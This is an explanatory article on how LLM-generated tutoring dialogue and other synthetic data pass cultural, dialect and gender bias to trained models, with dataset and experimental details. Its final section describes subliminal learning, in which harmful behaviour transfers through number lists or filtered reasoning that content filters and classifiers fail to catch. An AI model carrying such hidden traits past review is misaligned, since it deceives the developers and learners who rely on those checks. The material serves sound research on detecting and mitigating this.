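# Cultural and Linguistic Bias in LLM-Generated Training Data for AI Tutors

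## Synthetic tutoring dialogue and the kinds of bias it can carry

An AI tutor is a program that teaches by conversation, replying to a learner's questions and attempted answers with hints, corrections, explanations or questions of its own. Most recent AI tutors run on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers increasingly train these tutors on conversations that another LLM wrote, in whole or in part. That LLM learned from text in which some cultures, dialects and social groups appear more often than others, or appear mainly as stereotypes. It can reproduce these biases in the conversations it writes, and the tutor may then pick them up and pass them on to learners.

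Developers train an LLM in stages. During pretraining, the network predicts the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing, most of it from the web, and the developer adjusts its internal weights after each error. The network picks up grammar, facts and some arithmetic this way, along with whatever patterns the text contains about who does what and how people are supposed to talk. Fine-tuning continues this training on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour the developer wants, such as asking a guiding question where a general-purpose model would give the answer away.

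Synthetic data is training text written by a language model, called the generator. The model that developers fine-tune on this text is called the trained model. Researchers use the term "bias inheritance" when the generator's biases appear in the trained model. *AutoSynth* (2025), a paper on automating synthetic data production, treats bias inheritance as a known drawback of training a small model on a stronger model's output, though the method saves money on human annotation.

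### Why developers synthesise tutoring data

Real tutoring transcripts are scarce, for reasons that Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2023) gave in *MATHDIAL* and later dataset builders repeat. Recording lessons raises privacy concerns. Paying crowd workers to act out lessons is expensive, requires two people to be online at once, and tends to produce poor teaching. The public collections they found were small, with 391 role-played language lessons in one and 102 one-to-one chats in another. Two other sets, with 567 and 1,660 transcripts, came from noisy classrooms where a teacher talks to everyone at once. In their own pilot, a conversation between two people took 15 minutes on average, while a teacher working with a simulated learner finished one in about six.

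Much larger collections of genuine tutoring exist, but their owners keep them private. *TeachLM* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on authentic lessons improved the tutoring of leading models on all six of its benchmarks. *CONVOLEARN* (Sharma, Pea and Subramonyam, 2026) puts that training set at over 100,000 hours and notes that outsiders cannot get it. A platform that already runs an AI tutor can also log its conversations with real learners. *Discerning minds or generic tutors?* (2025) started from 7,899 such conversations about middle-school science, set 800 aside for evaluation after removing private details, and drew training examples from the rest.

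Some teams use real chats only as templates for synthetic ones. *Identifying High-Confidence Social Biases in LLMs for Trustworthy Conversational Tutoring Agents* (2026) removed identifying information from practice sessions between English learners and an AI tutor, extracted features such as typical errors and proficiency level, and had DeepSeek-V3.1 write 1,844 new conversations. These deliberately included biased content because the study's purpose was to test for stereotypes.

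Synthetic dialogue is cheaper than real dialogue, but it still costs money. *SocraticRepair* (2026) trained its programming tutor on only 1,213 generated dialogues because of the cost of generating, checking and regenerating them.

### How developers build the datasets

Macina and colleagues built MathDial from conversations between people and a language model. They took word problems from GSM8K, a public collection of grade-school mathematics, and had ChatGPT solve each one 50 times. The most common wrong answer became the learner's mistake. InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, then played a learner who had made that mistake, and a person with teaching experience tried to help the learner correct it. Before writing each turn, the teacher had to label its tutor move (what the turn does in the lesson) as a focusing question, a probing question, telling, or a generic remark. Ninety-one teachers,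 most of them British, produced 2,861 dialogues that average 17.3 words per utterance.

MathDial had also tried having a model write both sides of the dialogue, but abandoned this because it was error-prone. In the published sample, the simulated learner calculates that 24 divided by 6 is 3, and the simulated teacher says this is correct.

A year later, *SocraticLM* (Liu, Huang and colleagues) returned to fully generated dialogue, using a stronger model. In its dataset, SocraTeach, GPT-4 plays a Teacher, a Student and a supervising Dean.

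- The team first breaks each problem into a list of guiding questions. The Teacher's opening turn is simply the first question on the list, with no model involved.
- The Student part picks one of six cognitive states and answers accordingly. Five of the states are weaknesses (in understanding the problem, understanding the instruction, calculation, knowledge or eagerness to learn), and the sixth is a learner who is good at everything.
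- The Teacher part replies with a question that follows the list.
- The Dean part checks the reply against a set of rules, for instance that it should not hand over the answer and should read fluently, and rewrites it if it fails.
- The cycle repeats until the Teacher part marks the lesson as finished.

This produced 35,151 dialogues with a little over five rounds each. Learner turns average 16.4 words and tutor turns 30.3. The learner prompt specifies a primary school student in one of the six states but no country, home language or social background, so GPT-4 either fills those in or leaves them out.

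Both datasets are still in use: *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) fine-tunes a mathematics tutor on the two together.

Other projects involve people later in the process. For *Boosting Large Language Models with Socratic Method for Conversational Mathematics Teaching* (2024), GPT-4 drafted lessons around Chinese primary school exam questions, and three experts reviewed each one. They deleted more than 23% of the dialogues and altered more than 18%, which suggests roughly how much flawed material unreviewed datasets of that period contained. Reviewers catch wrong arithmetic more easily than bias. *NormDial* (2023), which presents a set of synthetic conversations about Chinese and American social norms, had people with experience of both cultures check every stage, but still acknowledges that the model's viewpoints might have entered the data.

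Synthetic tutoring dialogue need not be short. *Book2Dial* (Wang, Macina and colleagues, 2024) had two copies of GPT-3.5 discuss a textbook. The copy playing the teacher was given the whole section, while the other was given only material such as titles and summaries, so that it would have something to ask. The answers are about 85 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Human raters found that roughly a fifth of the question-and-answer pairs were factually inconsistent with the book. The paper's ethics statement covers privacy, misinformation and misuse, but not culture or dialect.

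The largest of these sets belongs to KMP-Bench, a test of mathematics tutors for children up to about age 14. *From Solver to Tutor* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which one model plans each lesson, including a personality for the tutor, a profile for the learner and a learning goal, and another model writes the plan out as conversation. For the 4,600 test dialogues, people read the plans and rejected 451 (7.6%). For the 150,000 training dialogues, a model did the checking.

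For ConvoLearn, Sharma and colleagues collected 2,134 dialogues on Californian middle-school earth science, in which 323 certified teachers from the United States tutored "Jamie", a learner simulated by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They wanted examples of six qualities of good tutoring, but they concede that their data "cannot fully overcome structural pretraining biases". They mean a pedagogical bias, the tendency of general-purpose models to explain when a good tutor would draw out the learner's thinking.

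Cultural responsiveness, one of the six qualities, means connecting a topic to the learner's own background. It accounts for only 9.0% of the dialogues, the smallest share of the six, because teachers could not work out how to do this for a simulated learner whose background was unknown. In one published exchange, a teacher asks Jamie for something from "your culture" that works as a protective layer. Jamie offers a jacket, then sunscreen, and later a sponge. Almost anyone could own these objects, but the teacher has little choice except to accept them as examples from Jamie's culture.

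| Dataset | Described by | Who writes the tutor | Who writes the learner | Typical length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MathDial | Macina and colleagues | Human teachers | InstructGPT | 17.3 words per utterance |
| SocraTeach | Liu and colleagues | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 30.3 words per tutor turn, 16.4 per learner turn |
| Book2Dial | Wang and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | About 85 tokens per answer |
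| ConvoLearn | Sharma and colleagues | Human teachers | Gemini 1.5 Pro | About 20 turns per dialogue |
| KMP-Bench | Shi and colleagues | A language model | A language model | 40 words per turn (test set) |

Who writes which side matters because of the way a dialogue becomes training material. Developers cut the conversation at each tutor turn. Everything before the cut is the input, and the tutor's next turn is the target. If *h* stands for the conversation so far plus whatever problem text the developer supplies, and the tutor's turn consists of the words w₁ to w_N, fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce

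loss = − Σₙ log p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁, *h*)

Training makes each word of the tutor's actual turn more probable, given the earlier words in that turn and the conversation so far, *h*. Macina and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Sharma and colleagues all split their dialogues this way, with the tutor's turns as targets. The learner's turns are part of *h*, so the model reads them but isn't trained to reproduce them. In MathDial and ConvoLearn, people wrote every target, and the generator's habits enter only through the simulated learner those people were answering. In SocraTeach, the generator also wrote nearly all the targets. The same is true for systems such as *MUSE* (2026), a programming tutor whose developers used a separate generator to write the tutor's replies.

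### Three kinds of bias in one word problem

An invented example helps separate the different meanings of "bias" here. Suppose a developer asks a generator for a short multiplication lesson for ten-year-olds and specifies nothing else. The generator writes this problem: "Emily buys 3 boxes of cupcakes for the school bake sale. Each box holds 6 cupcakes and costs $4. How much does Emily spend?" The learner, whom the generator names Marcus, answers, "She spend 18 dollars, cause it's 3 boxes and 6 in each." The tutor replies, "You mean 'she spends'. Read the problem again: what does the 6 count?" Marcus says, "The cupcakes. So 3 times 4, that's 12." The tutor ends the lesson with "Exactly, 12 dollars. Well done!"

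**Cultural defaults.** The generator supplied Emily, cupcakes, a bake sale and dollars because the developer's prompt did not specify these details. The arithmetic would work equally well with Amina buying chapatis in Kenyan shillings. One such lesson does no harm, but 35,000 of them, all set in the same sort of town, present one way of life as ordinary. Teaching habits can also be defaults, and they are harder to spot. The tutor here withholds the answer, asks a leading question and praises the result, whereas another tradition might start from a worked example. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of AI risks in education, describes a study in which ChatGPT's teaching texts on moral subjects frequently carried Western assumptions that could distort the Confucian ideas they were meant to convey.

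**Preference for one language variety.** "She spend" follows a rule of African American English, in which the verb often takes no -s after *he* or *she*, just as verbs in Standard American English take none after *they*. The tutor corrects the form as a mistake, even though this is a mathematics lesson and Marcus's error was in what to multiply. Bias can also come from omission. If the generator writes every learner in Standard American English, the model is trained on no examples of a good reply to "she spend" before a real child types it. Generated speech also tends to be too tidy. *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (Bunzeck and Padovani, 2026) found that it matches the vocabulary of real conversation with children but not its fragmented, messy form.

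**Differential treatment** cannot be detected from this dialogue alone. Detecting it requires a second copy that is identical except that the learner is named Connor instead of Marcus. Suppose that over thousands of such pairs, the tutor tends to ask Connor what the 6 counts and tends to tell Marcus that the answer is 12. A reviewer who saw either reply alone would consider it reasonable teaching, but Connor's group would get more practice in thinking. A test that changes only the demographic cue and compares the outputs is called a counterfactual audit. *LLMs are Biased Teachers* (2024) points out that a model can also infer a learner's group from a school's location, earlier conversations or the learner's own writing. In this dialogue, "she spend" would be enough for a guess.

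A developer can fix one kind of bias and leave the others in place. Macina and colleagues gave their simulated learners many different names and pronouns so that the data would reflect students of various backgrounds. This widens what the dialogues mention, but it does not change the variety of English the learners write in or guarantee that a tutor will treat students of different backgrounds alike.

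### The argument that tutoring dialogue carries little bias

Anyone who builds such a dataset could naturally answer these worries by saying that a mathematics lesson leaves little room for prejudice because it contains little besides mathematics. The numbered steps below set out this argument.

1. A generator's bias shows only where the generator has a free choice of what to write.
2. The turns of a tutoring dialogue are short and tied to a task, so they leave little free choice.
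3. Generated tutoring dialogue therefore carries little bias.
4. A tutor that developers train on such dialogue therefore takes on little of the generator's bias.

"Free choice" here means the range of continuations that would satisfy the prompt. The product of 3 and 4 has one right answer, but a story about a family can be written in countless acceptable ways, and a model chooses among them according to what pretraining made likely. *FineInstructions* (2026), which presents a large set of general instruction data not specific to tutoring, applies a related idea. It takes near-exact excerpts from existing documents and uses the generator mainly to rearrange them, to limit the bias and error the generator can add, though it acknowledges a marginal risk.

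Premise 2 fits some datasets better than others. SocraTeach is close to the ideal case because it has a fixed list of guiding questions and no model writes the opening turn. The premise also fits MathDial, whose 17-word utterances deal with a single wrong answer. It fits Book2Dial less well because the explanations are long, and KMP-Bench less well because a model invents the tutor's personality and the learner's profile before the lesson begins.

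Step 3 follows from the two premises if "bias" means the same thing throughout. A reader who thinks only of names and cupcakes will picture a different amount of free choice from one who also counts the decision to correct a verb, or to give one child a hint and another the answer. Step 4 also assumes that a dataset with little visible bias has little effect on a model trained on it. Reading the dialogues can establish how much visible bias they contain, but measuring their effect on a tutor requires training one and comparing it with the model it started from.

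## How a model inherits bias from generated training data

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a comparison of this kind in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, using biographies and opinion surveys instead of lessons. They fine-tuned language models on different mixtures of human and generated data, then tested how the models treated men and women, and people from four cultures.

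### Definition and a worked example

Let D₀ be the original, human-written dataset and Dₐ the data that a model *f* generates. The training set D is the two together, D = D₀ ∪ Dₐ, and the bias ratio is the generated share of it:

γ = |Dₐ| / |D|

The vertical bars denote the number of examples in a set. Fine-tuning *f* on D produces the model *f*′. Li and colleagues define bias inheritance as the propagation and amplification of bias through this fine-tuning. They look for it by comparing versions of *f*′ that differ in γ, with γ = 0 (no generated data) as the baseline.

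The cultural training set has 2,833 examples. The generator supplies about 142 of them at γ = 5%, 567 at 20%, and 1,417 at 50%, and the rest come from people. Because the total stays fixed, each generated example replaces a human one. A poor result at 50% could therefore come partly from losing about 1,400 human examples, and the design does not separate that loss from the effect of the generated text.

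The ratio also doesn't reflect how biased each generated example is, so a mildly slanted biography counts as much as a crude stereotype. A fully synthetic dataset such as SocraTeach has a ratio at or near 100%, twice the highest ratio in the experiment.

The definition covers bias that passes on unchanged as well as bias that grows. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, a study of automated marking, isolate the growth with a subtraction:

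amplification = Δ(model) − Δ(data)

Here Δ(data) is the gap between two groups in the training data, such as the difference in how often human markers gave each group the top score. Δ(model) is the same gap in the trained model's output. Suppose human markers give the top score to 25% of one group and 10% of another, and the model gives it to 27% and 9%. The gap has grown from 15 percentage points to 18, so the amplification is 3 points. A result of zero would mean the model reproduced the gap exactly.

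### The experiment

In the gender half of the study, each training example pairs a short biography with the person's profession. The 3,600 human biographies come from Bias in Bios, a collection drawn from the web. Half are about men and half about women, and they cover architects, dentists, nurses, painters, professors and software engineers. In the cultural half, each example pairs a question from an international opinion survey with an answer. The human answers are averages of the survey responses. The model generated the other answers in character, for instance as a person influenced by Spanish culture.

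Li and colleagues sorted the prompts for generated data along three dimensions. A contextual prompt describes one person, while a contrastive prompt contrasts two. A single prompt gives one characteristic, while an intersectional prompt gives several. An explicit prompt states the characteristic, while an implicit prompt suggests it only through a name. Because a name suggests gender, culture and ethnicity at once, implicit prompts are not divided into single and intersectional, which leaves six types. The gender half adds a seventh, neutral condition.

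| Condition | What the biography prompt gives the generator |
| --- | --- |
| Neutral | A profession |
| Contextual, single, explicit | A profession and a gender |
| Contextual, intersectional, explicit | An age, a gender and a culture |
| Contextual, implicit | A name |
| Contrastive, single, explicit | Two colleagues' genders, with a request to write about the outstanding one |
| Contrastive, intersectional, explicit | The same request, with two ages, genders and cultures |
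| Contrastive, implicit | The same request, with two names |

None of these prompts asks for a stereotype. The contextual ones only name an identity, which any developer who wants varied characters might do.

The main model was Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's open model with eight billion weights, which served as both the generator and the starting point for the trained model. The ratios were 0, 5, 10, 20 and 50%. After the gender training, the model had three tasks:

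- name the profession in 1,800 unseen biographies;
- suggest a salary for the person in a biography;
- choose one candidate for a job from eight names, a man's and a woman's from each of four cultures (Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish), when the prompt says that all eight have similar qualifications.

After the cultural training, the model classified 16,980 texts from 16 public test sets. Li and colleagues split these tests into those directly related to bias, such as detecting misogyny, homophobia or insults, and those indirectly related, such as detecting spam, vulgarity or hate speech. The model also wrote stories about characters with names from each culture, and the researchers counted the negative adjectives in the stories.

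### What changed after training

With every type and ratio of generated data, Llama became more accurate at naming men's professions and less accurate at naming women's. Suggested salaries rose for both, but more for men, so the pay gap widened in every condition except the contrastive implicit one. In the hiring task, Spanish men gained more selections than Spanish women, particularly at ratios of 5% and 10%, while Arabic candidates of both genders were selected less often in almost every condition.

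Explicit contrasts between two people and biographies that the generator wrote from a name alone did the most harm overall. Developers add names when they want a more varied set of learners, as Macina and colleagues did for MathDial. The result suggests that a generator can associate more with a name than the developer intended.

Performance on the directly related cultural tests dropped even at small ratios and kept dropping as the ratio rose. Stories about Arabic characters contained more negative adjectives at ratios of 20% and 50%, while stories about Spanish characters contained fewer at every ratio.

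On the indirectly related tests, by contrast, performance generally improved for all four cultures at ratios of 10 and 20%, and for Spanish it improved even at 50%. Li and colleagues suggest that the extra data helped the model generalise and pick up cultural nuance. The distinction between direct and indirect tests is unclear, though. The two Spanish tests classed as indirect use tweets to test detection of misogyny and of hate speech against women and immigrants, and it is hard to see why these are less directly related to bias than insult detection is. At the least, the finding means that developers cannot rely on a general benchmark to reveal inherited bias. After training on generated dialogue, a tutor could score higher on ordinary tasks while treating some groups worse.

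The direction of the change also depended on the model. In a larger run with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Li and colleagues replaced half of 89,600 biographies with generated ones. The model then suggested lower salaries for men and higher salaries for women, and men made up a smaller share of its hiring selections. A 7-billion-weight model from DeepSeek shifted the same way, but four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 shifted in the same direction as Llama, and the pay gap was generally wider in the larger models. Li and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o-mini's later training, which was meant to promote fairness among other values, had made it favour historically under-represented groups, and that fine-tuning on its own output strengthened this tendency. If so, a model inherits whatever bias its generator has, including bias that came from trying to make the generator fair.

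### Generated data with no mention of a group

A developer who requests a multiplication lesson doesn't specify a gender, a culture or a pair of rivals, so most prompts in this experiment are more loaded than a tutoring prompt would be. The neutral prompts are much closer because they contained only a request for a biography of, say, a nurse, yet they produced the widest disparities in the hiring task.

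Li and colleagues attribute this to a lack of gender balance in the generated biographies. That explanation fits poorly with their own count, in which Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men for every profession except architect. If a trained model only copied frequencies, women should have gained. Perhaps the biographies of women differed in content, or perhaps generated text shifts the model whatever its gender balance. The study lacks a further set of neutral biographies with equal numbers of men and women, which would help to decide between these explanations. The hiring task also gives the model an unusually free choice among eight equally qualified names, so a slight change in preference can change the result.

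Other researchers have trained models on generated data without trying to provoke bias. In *LLM See, LLM Do*, Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) had several open models answer about 52,000 everyday instructions from the public Alpaca collection, then fine-tuned models on the answers. Overall social-bias scores changed by up to 36% in relative terms. When Llama 2 13B was trained on answers from the smaller Llama 2 7B, its score for bias about disability rose from 7.71% to 13.88%, though its scores in the other categories of the same test tended to fall. The trained models did not reliably move towards the generator's bias profile, and some became less biased after training on answers from a more biased generator. A developer therefore cannot predict a tutor's biases by measuring the generator's.

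Shimabucoro and colleagues also found that models changed less when trained on their own output than on another model's. Li and colleagues mostly tested models trained on their own output, while tutor developers usually use output from a stronger model.

Some of what looks like inherited bias may be noise. In *What the Abstention Option Measures*, Rath (2026) trained small models on generated answers to the same kind of everyday instructions and compared them with models trained on human answers to identical prompts. The test questions were about people and did not give enough information to answer, so the fair response was to decline. Models trained on generated answers stopped declining a few percentage points more often than those trained on human answers, and only where the original model had declined reliably. Rath also ran each original model twice with no training in between. On the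 second run, the least reliable one gave stereotyped answers to 27% of the questions it had declined on the first. A study that skipped this check could report that variation as damage from training.

### Repeated training

Developers may train a tutor on generated dialogue, use that tutor to produce more, and train again. Li and colleagues simulated this with the neutral biographies, mixing them in each round with an equal number of new human-written ones. Over successive rounds, suggested salaries rose for men and fell for women, and Arabic candidates received fewer selections. Accuracy at naming professions eventually declined for everyone.

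Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, followed the process in more detail with a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and 27,752 biographies from 28 professions, without asking for biased text. In the "seeded" version, the model continued a human biography from its first 30 tokens. In the "few-shot" version, it was given three human biographies and wrote a new one. Each round of training either continued from the previous round's model or started afresh, in which case only the generated text carried over.

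For each profession, Proskurina and colleagues subtracted the share of women's biographies that the model classified correctly from the share of men's. They combined the squared differences into one score, the equal-opportunity gap, which is zero when the model is equally accurate for men and women in every profession.

| Round | Seeded, continued | Seeded, fresh start | Few-shot, continued | Few-shot, fresh start |
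| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (human text only) | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 |
| 1 | 15.84 | 17.51 | 16.36 | 16.39 |
| 2 | 15.37 | 17.40 | 18.82 | 16.44 |
| 3 | 15.90 | 14.15 | 15.64 | 18.15 |
| 4 | 20.37 | 18.34 | 13.93 | 19.66 |
| 5 | 19.38 | 17.92 | 13.45 | 18.90 |

The gap rose in all four versions after a single round, while repeated training on human biographies alone kept it at roughly 11 to 13. This is the best evidence here that ordinary generation can add bias, though it concerns one small model and one kind of text. The gap changed less regularly in later rounds. The few-shot gap under continued training shrank almost to where it began, but by then the model scored 24.63% on MMLU, a broad four-option knowledge test on which guessing yields 25%, so it had probably lost the ability to tell professions apart for both men and women.

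Proskurina and colleagues stress that bias grew while perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was still improving. But they measured perplexity on each round's own training text, and a model's own output is easy for it to predict. The first-round figures are better evidence that bias can grow without a large drop in performance. With seeded text and continued training, the gap widened by 2.66 points while the MMLU score fell only from 42.14% to 41.97%.

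Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, reached a more reassuring conclusion about later rounds. They gave models an artificial trait, such as superstitious optimism, flattery or contempt for humanity, and trained each model on the previous one's output. Under ordinary fine-tuning, the trait usually held steady or faded. It grew in only 12 of 270 trials in which models wrote free-form documents, and growth generally came with a loss of coherence, as when one "lucky" model ended up replying mostly in emojis.

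Growth was reliable only under continual preference training, in which each round starts with the model from the previous round and trains it to prefer one set of answers to another. The preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. When Roe and colleagues started each round from the original model instead, the growth mostly disappeared.

These results conflict less than they appear to. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified only if it rose at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, so they would have missed a small drift in how a model treats women. They also studied implanted personas, which may behave differently from associations a model picked up in pretraining. In the seeded version with a fresh start, the gap that Proskurina and colleagues measured jumped once and then showed no clear trend, much as Roe and colleagues would predict. That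 first jump is the main concern for a developer who fine-tunes a tutor once on generated dialogue, while amplification is more of a concern for one who keeps updating the same tutor from learners' preferences.

### Generated scores in essay marking

A model can also inherit bias from generated scores, not just generated prose. In *Cyborg Data*, North and Ormerod (2025) used such scores to train automated essay markers. They worked with PERSUADE, a collection of 25,996 essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12, each with a human score from 1 to 6. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on between 10% and 90% of the 15,594 training essays and had it score the rest. They then trained two much smaller models, ELECTRA and ModernBERT, on the human and machine scores together.

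The method saved a lot of human marking. With only 10% of the human scores, ELECTRA's agreement with human markers was 0.658, where 1 is perfect. Adding Llama's scores for the other 90% raised this to 0.809, close to the 0.813 it reached with human scores for every essay.

However, Llama gave lower scores than the humans did. North and Ormerod report the gap as a standardised mean difference, which is the difference in average score divided by the spread of the scores. With 10% human scores, it was −0.116 across the gender groups, −0.092 across the language groups (native speakers and English learners), and −0.132 for both disability and economic status. With 90% human scores, it shrank to between −0.010 and −0.019. These effects are small by the usual conventions.

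They also conflate strict marking in general with unequal marking. North and Ormerod conclude that Llama was harsher towards groups that have historically received lower grades. Their average scores support this only in part. Under human scoring, native speakers led English learners by 0.68 points. The lead was 0.58 with 10% human scores and 0.69 with 20%. The disability gap was 0.64 under human scoring, 0.57 at the 10% setting and 0.66 at the 20% setting. In the terms Wang and Wu's team use, there was little or no amplification, and the gaps narrowed somewhat at the 10% setting. American Indian or Alaskan Native pupils are a clearer case. Their average fell by 0.19 points at the 10% setting, compared with 0.08 for white pupils, but the training set contains only 68 of their essays.

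These group figures all describe the scores used for training. North and Ormerod did not break down the small models' marks on new essays by group, and the overall marks did not simply follow the training scores. ModernBERT learned from mostly machine scores that were too low on average, yet it marked the test essays slightly too high. The study therefore shows how a generator can put group-related shifts into a training set, but not how much of those shifts a trained model inherits.

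Generated data is not even necessary for a gap to widen. Wang and colleagues trained a marker for California's eighth-grade science test on human scores alone, and on all five questions it widened the gap between English learners and other pupils in how often they received the top mark, by 3.4 to 9.0%. The reason lies in how training averages errors. If group *g* supplies n_g of the *n* examples, its influence on each adjustment to the weights is

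(n_g / n) × (average adjustment that group *g*'s examples call for)

High-scoring English learners wrote fewer than 1% of the answers, so the model learned what a good answer looks like almost entirely from other pupils. Similarly, learners whose language variety the generator never writes have no influence on what a tutor learns from the generated data. A study of inherited bias therefore needs a comparison model trained on human data, because the gap between groups would widen somewhat even without generated data.

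### Explanations and attempts at mitigation

Li and colleagues offer three explanations for why models inherit bias, each involving a mismatch. The first is a mismatch in values. Llama's answers to survey questions differed from those of real respondents, and differed more for Arabic and Chinese culture than for Portuguese and Spanish. The second is that the neutral biographies included unequal numbers of men and women. The third is a mismatch in embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents a text internally. Those of generated and human texts mostly formed separate clusters. Li and colleagues observed these mismatches alongside the bias but did not remove them one at a time to see whether the bias also disappeared, and they call their analysis a conjecture.

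They did test a remedy for each. The token-based method puts a warning in front of every generated example, saying that the text may contain bias. The mask-based method replaces names and cultural labels with a blank marker and "he" or "she" with "they". The loss-based method adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

L_align = (average embedding of human examples − average embedding of generated examples)²

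The penalty pushes the model to represent the two kinds of text similarly. It compares only the averages, so in principle it could reach zero while the generated biographies of women still differed from those of men.

None of the three methods worked on every task. The warning did best at classifying biographies, where all three methods recovered some of the accuracy lost for women, but it helped little with hiring and could backfire by drawing attention to a contrast between groups. Masking worked best at a ratio of 5% and became less effective as the generated share grew, since names and pronouns are not the only sources of bias. It would also miss traits that a model picks up from text with no apparent connection to them (subliminal learning). *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) planted social biases this way, using innocuous stories and code. The penalty did best on salaries and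 hiring, but at a ratio of 50% some conditions remained worse than training with no generated data. Stories about different cultures barely improved under any method. Li and colleagues conclude that for such subtle biases, developers also have to change how they generate the data.

The benefits of debiasing a generator may not carry over to a model trained on its outputs. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) tested eight debiasing methods and found that models trained on a debiased model's outputs often relied on misleading correlations more than the debiased model itself did.

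Wang and colleagues had more success by generating high-scoring answers in the style of English learners, of which their data had few. GPT-4o took the scientific content of top-scoring answers by fluent speakers and expressed it in the style of learners' real answers, and a second model discarded results that did not look authentic. Adding 20 such answers per question reduced amplification on four of the five questions, with almost no change in accuracy. Asking GPT-4o to paraphrase the few existing answers did little, and on the hardest question it raised amplification from 0.0156 to 0.0223. The method depends on separating what a pupil knows from how the pupil writes, which is reasonable in a science or mathematics lesson but much harder in an English lesson.

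## Transfer through text that mentions no group

When Li and colleagues masked names, pronouns and cultural labels in generated data, some bias survived. Bias could survive even a stricter filter that deletes every name, stereotype and cultural reference and leaves only arithmetic, because experiments on subliminal learning show that a model can learn a bias from text that doesn't express it. The strength of this effect depends a great deal on how closely the trained model is related to the generator.

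### The number-sequence experiment

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) described the effect, and *Nature* published a version of the work in 2026. The main experiment has five steps.

1. They give a language model a trait through its system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a conversation. The prompt might tell the model that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. This model is the generator.
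2. They show the generator a few random numbers and ask it to continue the list.
3. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the owl prompt.
5. They ask the trained model for its favourite animal, in many different wordings, and count the answers.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, a follow-up study by Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), reports that the trained model picked owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. To check that training on numbers did not produce the preference by itself, Cloud and colleagues trained another copy on numbers the same model generated without the owl prompt.

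Harmful behaviour can transfer in the same way as a preference for a favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned a generator to behave harmfully, and models trained on its number lists picked up the behaviour, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Models trained on its step-by-step reasoning also picked it up, although the researchers had kept only correct answers with harmless reasoning. A developer who checks that a tutor's explanations are correct and inoffensive is applying much the same filter. Cloud and colleagues also looked for the trait by reading many examples and by asking language models to classify them, but neither method detected it reliably.

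### Why the starting weights matter

Each weight in a neural network affects many outputs, so a change that makes a model more likely to answer "owl" also slightly changes which numbers it writes. If a second copy with the same starting weights is trained to write those numbers, its weights move in a similar direction, and it also acquires the preference for owls. In a model with different starting weights, training on the same numbers changes the weights differently, and that change may have nothing to do with owls.

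Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for a single small training step. The argument is short if one assumes small changes and a squared-error measure of the gap between the two models' outputs. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and θ₀ + *d* the weights of the generator once it has the trait. On any given prompt, the generator's output differs from the original model's by about *Jd*, where *J* is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. A training step that reduces this gap changes the second model's weights by

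*s* = η *J*ᵀ*Jd*

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The dot product of *s* and *d* shows whether the step points the same way as the generator's own change:

*s* · *d* = η ‖*Jd*‖² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the step never points away from the generator, whatever the prompt is about. It points at least partly towards the generator whenever the two models' outputs differ.

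The proof covers one training step, whereas fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands, and it doesn't guarantee that the trait will appear in the trained model's answers. It also describes a generator with altered weights, but in the owl experiment the trait came from a prompt, which doesn't change the weights. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) discusses the proposal that a prompt acts like a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal state, and that training builds an approximation of that addition into the weights. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) created the generator's bias by adding such a list directly, and this bias transferred far more reliably than a prompted one.

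If the generator is the original model with no special prompt, *d* is zero and there is nothing to pass on. That fits the finding by Shimabucoro and colleagues that models changed less when they trained on their own output than on another model's.

The explanation also predicts that traits won't pass between unrelated models, and this is mostly what Cloud and colleagues found. Training on numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano passed traits to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier model.

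### The dispute over low-rank fine-tuning

Many developers save memory by fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). They freeze the model's original weights and train a small correction to each table of weights. If W₀ is an original table, the model uses

W = W₀ + (α/*r*) *BA*

where *B* and *A* are two narrow tables, α sets the strength of the correction, and *r*, the rank, is the width of *B*. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, the developer trains only 65,536 numbers in its place. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of them.

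Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect comes from this shortcut. In their tests on Qwen2.5-7B, transfer was weak at very low LoRA ranks, peaked at intermediate ranks and fell at high ranks. The peak was at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and there was no effect for dolphins at any rank. Transfer disappeared under full fine-tuning.

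They also found that transfer usually depended on using the same system prompt in training and testing. With a preference for wolves at rank 32, the trained model answered "wolf" 50.4% of the time when the prompts matched and 12.9% when they removed the prompt at test time, compared with 8.9% before training. The effect is therefore fragile in a laboratory, but this is less reassuring for a tutor, which may well run with the same system prompt its developers used in training.

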